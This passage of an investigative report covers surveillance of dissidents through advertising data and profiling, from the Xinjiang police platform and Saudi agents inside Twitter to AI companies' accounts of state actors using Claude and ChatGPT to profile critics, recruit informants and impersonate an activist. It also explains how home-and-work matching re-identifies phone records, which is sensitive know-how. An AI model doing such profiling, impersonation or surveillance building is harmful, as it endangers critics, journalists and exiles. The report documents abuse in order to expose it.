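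Discover-Tech could also follow people beyond its own advertisements through cookie matching, in which companies compare their codes for the same browser. Smalley reports that another group, which the researchers named Dark Cartographer, used the platform and weaknesses in mobile networks to connect advertising IDs to phone numbers. Where people must show identification to buy a SIM card, the state can link a phone number to a name.

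Confiant found signs of the advertisements on networks at the Pentagon, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Criminal Court, and Citizen Lab found similar evidence for the United Nations, NATO, the European Commission and more than a dozen national governments. The findings also included several unnamed media organisations in Mexico, Israel and Europe. With millions of advertisements shown every day, some would reach large organisations by chance, so an advertisement on a network does not mean that anyone there was a target.

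### The companies' replies

Rijo reports that Citizen Lab asked 13 companies for comment. Discover-Tech and Candiru did not reply by the deadline, and Reuters could not get an answer from either. Bindecy, Intelos and Xandr, the Microsoft advertising business whose list of segments became public in 2023, also did not respond to Citizen Lab.

Several advertising companies acted against Discover-Tech:

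- Google said that it had worked with both groups of investigators, and had removed the company from its platforms "for systematically violating our policies".
- IAB Europe, the industry's European association, suspended Discover-Tech from its list of approved vendors on 8 October. It told Reuters that an audit had found policy violations.
- Comcast said that its subsidiary Beeswax, which provides software for buying advertisements, had removed the company "following recent activity".
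- The mobile advertising company Vungle paused the company's access while it reviewed the case, according to EconoTimes.

Yandex, the Russian internet company whose advertising platform Discover-Tech had also used, did not answer Reuters.

Google and IAB Europe had both listed Discover-Tech as a certified or approved vendor since 2020. Kaňuchová notes that listing depends mainly on what companies declare about themselves. Discover-Tech also used the industry's system for recording consent under European data protection law, which helped it reach users in Europe. Removing one company does not close this route if its owners or a competitor can register another and make the same declarations.

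### Calls for an investigation

EFE's *Al Jazeera tilda de "atentado" contra la libertad de prensa el espionaje* (2026) reports that Al Jazeera condemned the spying as an attack on press freedom. In *Israeli ad-tech firm enables spyware targeting* (2026), CPJ calls on Israel and other authorities to investigate and hold those responsible accountable. Citizen Lab wants regulators to examine whether Discover-Tech and Candiru broke the law.

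Shah (2026) reports in *Senate Panel Told Cyberattacks on Pakistan Rose 123% After May 2025 Conflict* that members of a Pakistani Senate committee on information technology held a confidential briefing on 1 December 2026, where they examined how an advertisement on a Pakistani website could expose a visitor to spyware without a click. Between March and June, Discover-Tech had made more than 139.4 million bids for advertising space associated with Pakistani internet addresses, about 3.7% of its total and more than for any other country except Yemen.

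Many of those bids could concern the same people, and most bids do not win. The records do not show that anyone in Pakistan was infected. Officials also told the committee that cyberattacks on the country had risen by 123% since its conflict with India in May 2025, but that figure covers all kinds of attack, and nobody has linked the rise to Discover-Tech. A lawmaker described the meeting anonymously, so the public knows little about what the officials said or whether an investigation will follow.

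### Advertisements meant to frighten

An advertisement can also pressure someone through its message alone. In 2020 and 2021, the UK Home Office paid for Facebook and Instagram advertisements aimed at people in northern France and Belgium who might try to cross the English Channel in small boats. It selected them by location and language, and warned that they could drown or that Britain would send them back.

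The Home Office campaign shows that a government can use ordinary advertising tools to send a frightening message to a vulnerable group outside its borders. Its audience was migrants rather than dissidents. Some of them may have fled persecution, but the Home Office wanted to stop their journey, not to silence them for their opinions. It could also argue that a warning about drowning protects people.

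In February 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security announced a "hyper-targeted" campaign, also about immigration, that was more openly threatening. In it, the department's secretary, Kristi Noem, told immigrants who broke the law that "we will hunt you down".

Another government could use the same settings to reach exiles. Advertisements aimed at Uyghur or Persian speakers in one European city could make the whole community feel watched. If the government had a list of known activists' advertising IDs or email addresses, it could show the advertisements only to them. An advertising platform might reject an explicit threat, but its reviewers could easily miss the threat in a photograph of an activist's street.

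There is no well-documented case of a government using advertisements to threaten individual critics. In the closest examples, governments denounced critics to a wider audience or used a channel other than advertising. During the Hong Kong protests of 2019, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua paid to promote Twitter posts that portrayed the protesters as violent. Twitter then stopped accepting advertisements from state-controlled media. The posts were propaganda for a wider audience rather than personal threats to individual protesters.

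In January 2014, people near clashes between police and protesters in Kyiv received a text message saying they had been registered as participants in a mass disturbance. The sender selected them by their phones' location, as a location-based advertiser would, but did not send the message through an advertising system. Ukraine's phone companies denied sending it.

A threat in an advertisement would be hard to document, because it might appear once on one person's screen and then disappear. The recipient might not recognise it as personal. But governments may also have little reason to make threats this way. An official who knows a critic's phone number can call or text without an advertising company's approval, and the critic will know who the message is for.

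## In which cases has profiling been used against critics?

Governments have used profiles to choose whom to detain, and a technology company has used them to look for journalists' sources. The strongest evidence of harm comes from cases in which the data belonged to a state or a platform, or was already public. Evidence that any government has used purchased advertising data to find a particular critic is much weaker.

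### Four levels of proof

Reports about surveillance often run together four claims that need different evidence:

- **Capability:** the data or tool could expose a critic.
- **Access:** a government or another hostile actor has bought it or obtained it in some other way.
- **Use:** someone has used it on critics.
- **Harm:** an identifiable person has suffered because of that use.

A contract shows that a government had access to a surveillance tool, but not that it used it. Hungary and El Salvador both bought Webloc, for example, but nobody has shown that either country used it to search for a journalist. Similarly, if someone was arrested while their data was on sale, that does not prove the police used the data to find them.

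The table gives the highest level for which each case has good public evidence.

| Case | Data | Level | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police platform in Xinjiang | State records, checkpoints, phone inspections | Harm | How much the software decided and how much officials did |
| Foreign students in the US | Public posts, articles and a private website's files | Harm | The government's motive |
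| US Catholic official | Bought dating-app data | Harm | Who supplied the data; he was not a government's critic |
| Saudi agents at Twitter | Private account details | Use | Whether the leak led to a particular arrest |
| ByteDance and journalists | TikTok users' IP addresses | Use | How high in the company the plan went |
| Dossiers on Portland protesters | Social media and government records | Use | What happened to the people in them |
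| Mobilewalla's protest analysis | Bought phone locations | Capability | Whether anyone used it against protesters |
| Basma Mostafa in Berlin | A data broker's free sample | Capability | Whether Egypt had the data |

### Xinjiang's police platform

About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang, in north-west China. The authorities have detained them en masse since late 2016, and credible estimates put the number in "political education" camps at up to one million. Officials chose many of the detainees with the help of the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a system that combines records about residents and flags people for investigation.

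Researchers got their best evidence of how the central system works from the phone app that police use to communicate with it. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), the Berlin security company Cure53 reverse-engineered a copy of the app from November 2017. The researchers had no password, so they never saw the central system or any real person's file. They read the app's source code and reconstructed many of its screens, and someone who knew the app recognised the screenshots.

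The app prompts officials to record a person's height, blood type, car, bank account, relatives and political affiliation, all linked to a national identity number. The central system adds data from cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones and computers. It also uses data on electricity use, parcel deliveries and the movements of phones and vehicles.

People can be investigated for ordinary behaviour, such as using a phone registered to someone else, using more electricity than normal or leaving their registered area without permission. Officials also look for people who avoid their neighbours or seldom use the front door. The app lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, Viber and many of the virtual private networks (VPNs) that people use to get around censorship.

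Much of this requires no artificial intelligence. Human Rights Watch found simple "if A, then B" rules, such as one that triggers an investigation if a car's driver is not its registered owner. The central system may use more advanced methods, but the researchers could not see it. In Xinjiang, officials could simply decide which behaviour was suspicious and write it into the software, whereas the statistical models that infer Americans' politics from Likes rely on patterns found in data.

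A leaked bulletin gives an idea of what happened to the people it flagged. According to the Xinjiang Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), the system sent local governments in southern Xinjiang the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons" between 19 and 25 June 2017. The bulletin reports these results:

| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
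|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Not detained for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |

These figures leave about 400 people unaccounted for, and some regional figures in the English translation do not match the totals. But they clearly show the general pattern, in which officials sent nearly two-thirds of the people flagged to the camps and opened criminal cases against very few within about a week.

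The flags contained obvious errors. Officials found that some of the people had moved away or died, others were using someone else's identity papers, and phones were not registered in their users' real names. Their superiors called people who were difficult to check "risks within risks" and ordered a more intensive search, treating the false alarms as grounds for further suspicion rather than as reasons to trust the system less.

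### The people on the Aksu List

Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) examines a leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 people detained in Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang, between mid-2016 and late 2018. The spreadsheet gives each person's name, detention date and usually a sentence or two on why the IJOP flagged them.

Officials detained people for studying the Quran without permission, wearing a veil, travelling to Turkey, using a file-sharing app called Zapya or repeatedly switching off their phones. One woman was detained for visiting the city of Kashgar once and spending one night in another city, Hotan, both in 2013. Some entries list no behaviour, only that the person was "generally untrustworthy" or born after 1980.

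About 10% of the entries mention terrorism or extremism, but none contains an allegation that the detainee committed, planned or encouraged violence. About four in five of the people in this group were included because a relative had downloaded forbidden material or been detained for terrorism or extremism.

The list links the detention of a woman whom the researchers call Ms. T to specific phone calls. The IJOP had flagged her for "links to sensitive countries", and her entry records four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, timed to the second. When the researchers rang the number, Ms. T's sister answered. She said police had questioned Ms. T about her around the date on the list. She later heard through an intermediary that Ms. T was working in a factory and could go home only at weekends, and she believed the work was forced.

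Human Rights Watch checked the list in several other ways. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 names as those of close relatives. The researchers found 14 of the 27 Chinese mobile numbers on the messaging app WeChat, and most of the profiles fitted Uyghurs from Aksu. They also searched for court judgments against 20 people and found none, but the public database is far from complete.

The Chinese government disputes this kind of evidence. When ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, published the June 2017 bulletin and other leaked papers in 2019, the government called them "pure fabrication and fake news". Its embassy in London said that Xinjiang had no detention camps, only vocational centres set up to prevent terrorism. That reply came before the Aksu List was published, and it does not explain how a fabricated document could contain details that relatives abroad later confirmed.

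It is harder to determine how much the software mattered. An official who worked with the IJOP told Human Rights Watch that the authorities had set quotas for arrests, and "so we began to arrest people randomly", including drunks and people who argued with their neighbours. Later, overworked officials asked flagged people leading questions and filled in the answers that would close the case. Even without the software, some of those detained would probably have been sent to a camp. But the IJOP could detect a few phone calls that no local official would have known about, as it did with Ms. T.

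Most of the people on the list had never publicly criticised the government. They were dissidents only because the state treated their religion, relatives or habits as disloyal. The police used commercial records but did not need an advertising company to learn about them. The Intercept (2021) obtained a police database from Ürümqi, Xinjiang's capital, which showed that the authorities collected shopping and banking records from Muslim minorities, along with millions of text messages, contacts and call records. Reports of building work in the region continue. C4ADS (2026), a US research organisation, found references to American and Taiwanese technology in government documents from 2024 and 2025 about data centres there.

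### Saudi agents inside Twitter

The Saudi government had no comparable power over Twitter, an American company, so it paid for inside help. Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's partnerships with media organisations in the Middle East and North Africa, and Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, was a Twitter engineer. According to the US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*, Saudi officials and a go-between persuaded both men to look up users who had criticised the government. The information included email addresses, phone numbers, dates of birth and IP addresses, which can help locate the person behind an anonymous account.

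A jury in San Francisco convicted Abouammo in August 2022. The US Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison* summarises the evidence. In December 2014 a Saudi official met him in London and gave him a watch that Abouammo later valued at $42,000. Abouammo then began repeatedly viewing private information about several accounts, at least one of which belonged to an influential critic of the royal family. The official also sent two payments of $100,000 to a bank account in Lebanon.

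In June 2026 the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned his conviction for giving the FBI a fake invoice, because prosecutors had tried him on that charge in California although he had made the invoice in Seattle (Raymond, 2026, *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*). The ruling left in place his convictions for fraud and for acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. He had been out of prison for a year when the court ruled.

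Alzabarah never stood trial. He flew out of the United States the day after Twitter's managers confronted him, and emailed his resignation on the way. Prosecutors say he continued to work for Saudi Arabia.

Abouammo's conviction is strong proof that critics' data was misused, because a jury heard the evidence and found that he had passed on the data for money. The conviction does not show what Saudi Arabia then did with it.

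The best-known possible victim is Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, a Saudi aid worker who ran an anonymous account that mocked the royal family. On 12 March 2018 men took him from his Red Crescent office in Saudi Arabia, and a colleague told his family that the men were secret police. His family says that his captors broke his hand, smashed his fingers and told him, "this is the hand you write and tweet with". In April 2021 a court sentenced him to 20 years in prison and a further 20-year travel ban. The prosecution's evidence included printouts of 200 of his tweets. PEN America's *Abdulrahman Al-Sadhan* records that in March 2026 he was still in custody at an unknown location, with no contact with his family.

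His sister Areej sued Twitter and Saudi Arabia on her own behalf and his in the US District Court for the Northern District of California (*Al-Sadhan v. Twitter Inc*, 2024). The siblings allege that the two employees opened more than 6,000 users' profiles, found al-Sadhan's details in 2015 and passed them on, and that Saudi agents watched him for years before the arrest. Judge Edward Chen, who had also sentenced Abouammo, dismissed the case against Twitter in February 2024. He found that the main claim was filed after a four-year deadline and that the other did not meet the legal requirements, so no court has tested whether the leak exposed al-Sadhan.

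Fortune's *Saudi who anonymously mocked the kingdom sues Twitter after being exposed* (2023) calls it "a mystery" how the government linked him to the account. The leak is a plausible explanation, but he was arrested about three years after it. An acquaintance could have identified him, or the police could have found his name another way.

Another Saudi dissident, Omar Abdulaziz, sued Twitter for failing to protect his account from the same infiltration. According to Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Hack Suit by Saudi Dissident Gets Thrown Out on Appeal* (2024), a divided appeals court held that his 2019 suit came too late because he had reason to discover the problem by 2016.

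Such deadlines are hard to meet for people who do not know that anyone has looked them up. In December 2015 Twitter emailed a small group of users to warn that "state-sponsored actors" might have targeted them. The message did not mention Saudi Arabia or the involvement of Twitter's own employees, and al-Sadhan says he never saw it.

### ByteDance looks for leaks

In 2022 employees of ByteDance, the Chinese company that then controlled TikTok, used the app's data to look for journalists' sources. The company's internal audit team wanted to know who was giving reporters the internal material they used in their stories.

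Forbes reported in October 2022 that a team at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, had planned to use the app to monitor particular Americans' locations. TikTok replied that nobody had used the app to target journalists and that it did not collect precise GPS locations in the United States. Two months later, ByteDance admitted that employees had looked up the IP addresses of reporters and a few people connected with them, to see whether a reporter had been in the same place as an employee suspected of leaking. The company dismissed four people.

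The reporters included Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times and Emily Baker-White, who had broken many of the stories. Criddle later said that her TikTok account was in her cat's name, but the employees still found it.

ByteDance's admission makes this one of the clearest cases, but the company said the team's search had not found the source of the leaks. An IP address may reveal only a person's city or internet provider. There is no public evidence that the Chinese government ordered the search or received its results. ByteDance was protecting its own secrets, as any company with a large store of location data might be tempted to do.

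### Protesters' phones and protesters' posts

The murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer in May 2020 led to protests across the United States. People often mention two cases from these protests together, one based on advertising data and the other mainly on social media.

In June 2020 the data broker Mobilewalla published an analysis of 16,902 phones that it had detected at protests in Atlanta, Los Angeles, Minneapolis and New York over one weekend. It estimated the owners' age, gender and ethnicity, and where they had come from. BuzzFeed News reported that the protesters did not know the company was tracking them. Mobilewalla's chief executive said the company did the analysis to satisfy its employees' curiosity, not for the police.

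The published report contained percentages rather than names, but Mobilewalla could not have calculated those percentages without a record for each phone. The same records could have shown where a protester slept. The US Federal Trade Commission later alleged that the company had gathered some of its data from advertising auctions, including auctions it had lost. The case proves that a company in the advertising trade could trace protesters, but nobody has shown that a police force used the analysis to find one.

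In the second case, the US Department of Homeland Security compiled dossiers on Black Lives Matter protesters in Portland, Oregon. Citizen Lab cites an internal review, published by Senator Ron Wyden, which found that the department had used Tangles for this work. The dossiers, which staff called "baseball cards", contained details such as a person's social media activity, travel and criminal history. Some covered people arrested for minor offences. Several analysts had questioned whether the work was lawful.

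Tangles mainly searches public posts, while Webloc covers phone locations. The Portland review is therefore good evidence that officials profiled protesters, but not that they tracked protesters' phones with advertising data. It also does not establish that a dossier led to any particular person being harmed.

*Social Media Surveillance* (Shahbaz and Funk, 2019) describes how US Customs and Border Protection compiled a secret list of 59 activists, journalists, lawyers and Facebook group administrators for officers to question more closely at the Mexican border. Nine of the cases led to arrests. London police reportedly kept dossiers on nearly 9,000 activists, many with no criminal record, using location tracking and software that judged the tone of their posts.

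### Foreign students in the United States

In 2025 the US government began using students' published opinions to decide whether they could stay in the country. Axios reported in March that the State Department would use AI to search the social media accounts of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas, the Palestinian armed group. In June the department told applicants for student and exchange visas to set their accounts to public so that officials could read them.

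Evidence of how officials chose their targets emerged that summer, when university teachers' associations took the government to court. Peter Hatch, a senior immigration enforcement official, testified that a special team had worked through more than 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission. Canary Mission is an anonymously run website that publishes files on people it accuses of hatred towards Israel, the United States or Jews. From all the names it reviewed, the team produced between 100 and 200 reports on individuals.

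One report concerned Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University in Massachusetts. A year earlier, she and three other students had written an article in the student newspaper urging the university to divest from companies with ties to Israel. Canary Mission then published a file on her. In March 2025 the State Department revoked her visa and plain-clothes officers, some of them masked, seized her in the street. The government held her in Louisiana for more than six weeks before a federal judge ordered her release.

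The government said that a visa is a privilege and that it was removing people who supported terrorism. In September 2025 Judge William Young rejected that account and ruled that officials had deliberately singled out non-citizens for pro-Palestinian speech, violating the First Amendment's protection of free expression.

Öztürk's case is strong proof of harm because the person, the file and the officials' reasons are all on record. However, it involved very little inference, because she had signed her article and nobody needed to work out her politics from her shopping or match a phone to her name. The profiling consisted of a private website collecting thousands of such files for free and a government team processing them quickly enough to act on them.

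### A priest and a dating app

The clearest case of bought app data harming a named person involved a news site rather than a government. In July 2021 The Pillar, a Catholic news site, drew on such data to report that Monsignor Jeffrey Burrill, general secretary of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops, had regularly used Grindr, a dating app for gay men, and had visited gay bars. Burrill, who held the conference's most senior staff position, resigned just before the article appeared.

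The Pillar had obtained commercial app data covering parts of 2018, 2019 and 2020. The records included a code for each device but not its owner's name. To find Burrill, the site looked for a phone that was often at the bishops' headquarters and at his residence. It then checked the match against other places connected with him, including a family holiday home. One phone matched, and its records also showed almost daily use of Grindr.

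The Pillar, a small newsroom, used the home-and-work method of re-identification on one man. In 2023 the Washington Post reported that a Denver group, Catholic Laity and Clergy for Renewal, had spent at least $4 million on dating-app data to identify priests, and had shared information with bishops. Grindr said it did not believe it was the source of The Pillar's data. But the Wall Street Journal later found that Grindr users' locations had been on sale through an advertising network from at least 2017 until Grindr cut off the location data in early 2020.

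Burrill was not a dissident, and The Pillar argued that the conduct of a senior church official was a matter of public interest. But the method did not depend on who he was or why someone wanted to expose him. A government could buy similar data on an opposition politician and pass the results to a friendly newspaper without appearing in the story.

### An exile in Berlin

Basma Mostafa, an Egyptian journalist, lives in exile in Berlin, where people have followed and threatened her. In April 2026, German media reported that a data broker's free sample contained location data showing her home and other places she visited. CPJ reports that she fears the Egyptian authorities used such data to find her, but this remains unproven.

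Her fear is reasonable, because someone was following her and anyone who persuaded the broker to send a sample could have learned where to wait for her. But there is no public evidence that Egypt had this dataset or a similar one. Someone could also have found her by following her home from a public event or by using an informant or spyware. The Egyptian embassy in Berlin did not answer CPJ's questions.

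If the people who followed her had appeared at a place she visited only once, just after her phone recorded her there, that would be a reason to suspect they had used location data. If they had appeared only at her home or at announced events, that would not suggest any particular source. Even a close match in timing would not show whether the location came from a broker, from spyware or from someone who knew her plans.

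Byron Tau, who first reported that US agencies were buying phone locations, told CPJ that someone had tried to have a White House reporter tracked during President Trump's first term. The reporter had obtained information that was embarrassing but not classified. Tau had spoken to the person who received the request. That person anonymously confirmed to CPJ that they had been asked to track a journalist based in the United States, and said they had refused. They would not reveal who had asked. This is evidence that someone wanted the reporter tracked, but Tau did not know whether anyone else had agreed to do it.

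### Why purchased data leaves so little proof

No government is publicly known to have used bought advertising data to find a particular critic who then came to harm. Police in Tucson, Arizona, came closer than most when they used their Cobwebs system to monitor protests, but nobody has reported that they pursued a protester as a result.

Governments may rarely use advertising data against critics because they have better sources. Chinese police can look up a resident's calls by name, and Saudi Arabia could get an account's phone number from a Twitter employee. Advertising data is patchier, and the buyer still has to work out whose phone it is. It is most useful when the critic lives abroad, where the state's own records don't reach. Even then, governments can use spyware and informants, which can also reveal what the critic says.

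The other explanation is that governments use it without anyone finding out. Almost every documented case became public because somebody inside kept a record and somebody else released it. A source leaked the Aksu List, Twitter could check which accounts its employees had opened, and a senator published the Portland review. AI companies have exposed surveillance operations run with Claude or ChatGPT because they could read what the operators had typed. The Pillar is an exception because it published its own findings.

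A data broker has much less to reveal, because once it has sold a file of phone movements, the buyer can search the file on its own computers without the broker learning whose phone it was looking for. Even if the broker knew, it could not easily warn that person, because it may have only an advertising ID. Twitter's warning in 2015 was vague, but Twitter at least had its users' email addresses. The attack on Al Jazeera through advertisements left evidence because it had to contact the victims' devices, whereas a buyer can look up a phone's location in the file without contacting the phone.

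Police can also keep the data out of court. If officers use it to find an organiser's flat and then watch who comes and goes, their report may describe only what they saw from the street. A defence lawyer would then have no reason to ask how they found the address.

The lack of known cases establishes little about how often advertising data has been used against critics. If each use had a 1% chance of becoming public, independently of the others, there would still be a 37% chance that none had come to light after 100 uses (0.99^100), and about a 5% chance after 300. If the risk of exposure were 0.1%, a government could use the data 1,000 times and still have a 37% chance of keeping every case secret. Nobody knows the real figure, and it probably varies between countries. It is likely to be higher in the United States than in a country where a journalist could go to prison for asking about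 a surveillance contract.

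## What have AI models changed?

Watching many people used to take a large staff. Analysts read what the targets wrote, translators worked through the foreign-language material, and engineers built the tools that collected and stored it. An agency with ten analysts had to choose whom to watch. If language models can do these jobs, an agency can also watch people it would once have ignored.

Experiments suggest that AI models can do some of the work of profiling and identifying people. Lee and colleagues used models to infer party allegiance from everyday posts, and Lermen and colleagues used an AI agent to identify pseudonymous users for a few dollars each. Outsiders depend mostly on AI companies to learn whether governments use models this way, because the companies can read what their users type.

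The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). Its surveillance chapter covers operations that the company found and disrupted between January and July 2026. The users had links to governments in China, Iran and Mali, or to a commercial surveillance company. All of them used Claude, but none used Anthropic's most powerful models. They worked with social media posts, phone-network records and state databases rather than purchased advertising data, but a model that can sort people by their posts could probably also sort them by the apps on their phones.

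### Analysts

In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial system to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf region. The user gave Claude about 25 posts at a time, and Claude returned each poster's location, political leaning and demographic group (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural), with a confidence rating for each. The system also sorted people abroad into supporters and opponents of the government, and produced briefings in formal Arabic that looked like government reports.

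Anthropic concluded that the user was either S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company, or someone acting for it. The system closely matched one described in an S2T brochure, which the journalism network Forbidden Stories had found in leaked Colombian military files and reported on in 2023. According to the brochure, later steps included getting into private chat groups and breaking into phones. Anthropic caught the system at the pilot stage and found no evidence that anyone had taken those steps against real people.

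The confidence ratings came from Claude, and Anthropic does not report checking them. Lee and colleagues found that a model's high-confidence answers were more accurate than its low-confidence ones, but nobody has shown that this holds for Persian posts.

A Chinese operation is the best evidence that models replace analysts. It compiled files on senior Catholic cardinals in Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, the Tibetan administration in exile and members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Some targets were private citizens. Each file listed the person's China-related activities, any scandals and anything officials could use as leverage. The users also collected birth dates, immigration dates and floor plans of religious buildings.

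According to Anthropic, this work once took many teams of analysts, and a single office now produces thousands of investigations a month. Two thousand a month would be about 90 per working day, which would take 45 analysts if each could finish two a day by hand. However, Anthropic does not explain how it knows the earlier staffing or what counts as an investigation, and a short summary of one news article takes much less work than a file on a cardinal.

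Other Chinese cases involved less material. One contractor's system turned 15 to just over 30 foreign news articles a day into government briefings that scored each item for political sensitivity. One person could read that many articles, so the system might have slightly reduced the client's staff costs without letting it watch many more people.

Three more accounts belonged to users connected with local police and state security in China, where officials call the suppression of unrest "stability maintenance". One user, apparently a police academy student, had Claude produce guidance that named 10 private citizens for "control". This control included stopping people from petitioning the authorities, summoning them for coercive questioning, and monitoring their movements and communications. A police officer could easily have written a list of 10 names by hand. Anthropic does not report whether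 the police used the list or what happened to the people on it.

Officials used the other two accounts in their daily office work. A city's cyber police unit had Claude query a government surveillance database and write reports for supervisors. A state security bureau produced daily briefings on critics abroad, and asked Claude for the meeting point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. The bureau also wrote a manual on using AI for this work.

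In Iran, two units used 16 Claude accounts. One unit analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. At ten seconds per tweet, one person would need about 431 hours, or almost 11 working weeks, to read them all. The saving is modest, and some of it did not depend on a language model, because ordinary software has long been able to work out who replies to whom in a large set of tweets. The same organisation claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, but Anthropic does not say how many of those profiles involved Claude.

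### Translators and engineers

The change is easiest to see in translation. A Chinese-speaking user who spoke no Arabic tried to recruit informants in Syria who could report on Uyghur fighters in the country's new army. Claude wrote messages in the Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. Without Claude, the user would have needed an interpreter who knew the dialect and could keep the operation secret.

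The user had also collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude helped identify people who might be open to pressure because they had money problems or had lost faith in their cause. The user looked especially for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, whom Chinese police could threaten.

The same user was also monitoring Uyghur journalists abroad, who are closer than soldiers to what most people mean by dissidents. The user planned to get the journalists' accounts suspended through mass complaints and to attack them with automated accounts. Anthropic describes this plan but does not report that anyone carried it out.

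A single consultant also used Claude for engineering work, designing Lakana 360, a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, recognises people by voice when they change SIM cards, and flags anyone who uses encryption or a VPN. It can also produce a file on the owner of any phone number.

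Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but at the consultant's request, the component that writes the files does not check for one. Only one person had to be willing, whereas a team of engineers might have included someone who objected or told a journalist.

The second Iranian unit used Claude to build a Firefox extension that looked like a tool for finding prayer times but harvested the identities of social media users. The unit also built tools to find the people behind anonymous messaging accounts and phone numbers. These tools and the platform in Mali suggest that a small agency can now build some of what it would once have had to buy from a company such as Penlink, though it still needs access to the data. Claude could design software to process Malian phone calls, but only the state could make the networks provide them.

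### An opposition group does it too

The People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK) is an exiled opposition group that wants to overthrow the Iranian government. Anthropic linked it and its political wing, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), to an operation that profiled people inside Iran. The operation collected data from more than 500 social media channels and grouped people by city, age, occupation, political views and whether the authorities had arrested them. It then analysed about 52,000 messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people.

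The operators also impersonated a real activist. They had Claude read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to copy his style, then used it to hold political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI.

The group was building files on these people's politics without their consent. It wanted to persuade them, not imprison them, but a file that records someone's opposition views and past arrests would be very useful to Iranian intelligence if it leaked.

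### How sure Anthropic is

The table gives the confidence that Anthropic stated for each attribution. Where it gave no level, the table says so.

| Operation | Who Anthropic thinks was responsible | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling platform for the Gulf | S2T, or someone acting for it | None given |
| Recruitment of informants in Syria | A contractor for Chinese state security | Low |
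| Files on religious figures | A group aligned with the Chinese government | None given |
| List of 10 people for "control" and related work | Users linked to local Chinese police and state security | None given |
| Daily briefings from foreign news | A contractor for Chinese government clients | Medium |
| Tweet analysis and Firefox extension | Units linked to Iranian paramilitary and domestic security agencies | High |
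| Lakana 360 | A consultant working with Mali's intelligence service | "Likely" |
| Profiling and impersonation in Iran | People linked to the MEK and NCRI | None given |

Anthropic's "low" and "medium" ratings describe its confidence that the user was a contractor rather than a state agency. It did not express similar doubt that the Syrian operation was aligned with the Chinese government. In the MEK case, at least four of the people involved worked for official NCRI media outlets, but Anthropic could not verify how much the leadership controlled the operation.

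Anthropic can see what a user asks and what Claude answers, but usually not what happens next. By the four levels of proof, most of these cases are good evidence of use, but none proves harm to a named critic. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases, so they don't show how common this kind of work is.

### A Chinese campaign with hundreds of staff

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) is less consistent with the idea that AI replaces staff. It describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had the model edit progress reports on "cyber special operations" against critics in China and abroad. According to these reports, 300 people worked on such operations in the user's province, and other provinces had similar teams. They used thousands of fake accounts on more than 300 foreign platforms.

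The teams used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing. They seem to have relied mainly on models they ran on their own computers, including the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. But much of the work still needed people. Officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives. Others reportedly posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, apparently in the United States, that their public statements had broken the law.

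The user had an obvious reason to make the teams look busy and successful, but OpenAI found public traces of several of the activities the user described. The user mentioned a false rumour that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, and Voice of America had reported in 2023 that fake obituaries and pictures of gravestones were spreading online. The user also claimed to have filed thousands of complaints that got another dissident, Hui Bo, restricted on X. In November 2025 his account was restricted, and X's search results showed impostors instead.

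OpenAI could not verify the staff numbers, the use of particular AI models, or claims that some dissidents had posted less or given up because of the harassment. By the user's own account, one unit had published more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (less than 0.3%) got over 300 shares or comments.

The two companies' evidence may be compatible. Models save the most time on reading, translating and summarising, while harassment also requires accounts that look real and sometimes an in-person visit. Agencies may also use the time analysts save to watch more people instead of cutting staff. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, said AI was making surveillance cheaper and more efficient rather than fundamentally changing whom governments target.

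OpenAI's next report on China, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), is mainly about propaganda, but it also describes users who appeared to work for a Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They asked ChatGPT for public information about Li Ying, who publishes news and protest footage from China as "Teacher Li", and for short comments insulting him. The model refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks.

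Another group asked ChatGPT to design a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send alerts. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it. OpenAI could not establish which institution these users worked for. It also described an earlier case in which Chinese government entities asked for help with a proposal to track the travel of Uyghurs and people they considered high-risk.

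Li appears in both of OpenAI's reports and in Anthropic's, which describes Chinese police monitoring his account. Each company saw only the part of this activity that involved its own product.

### Refusals and bans

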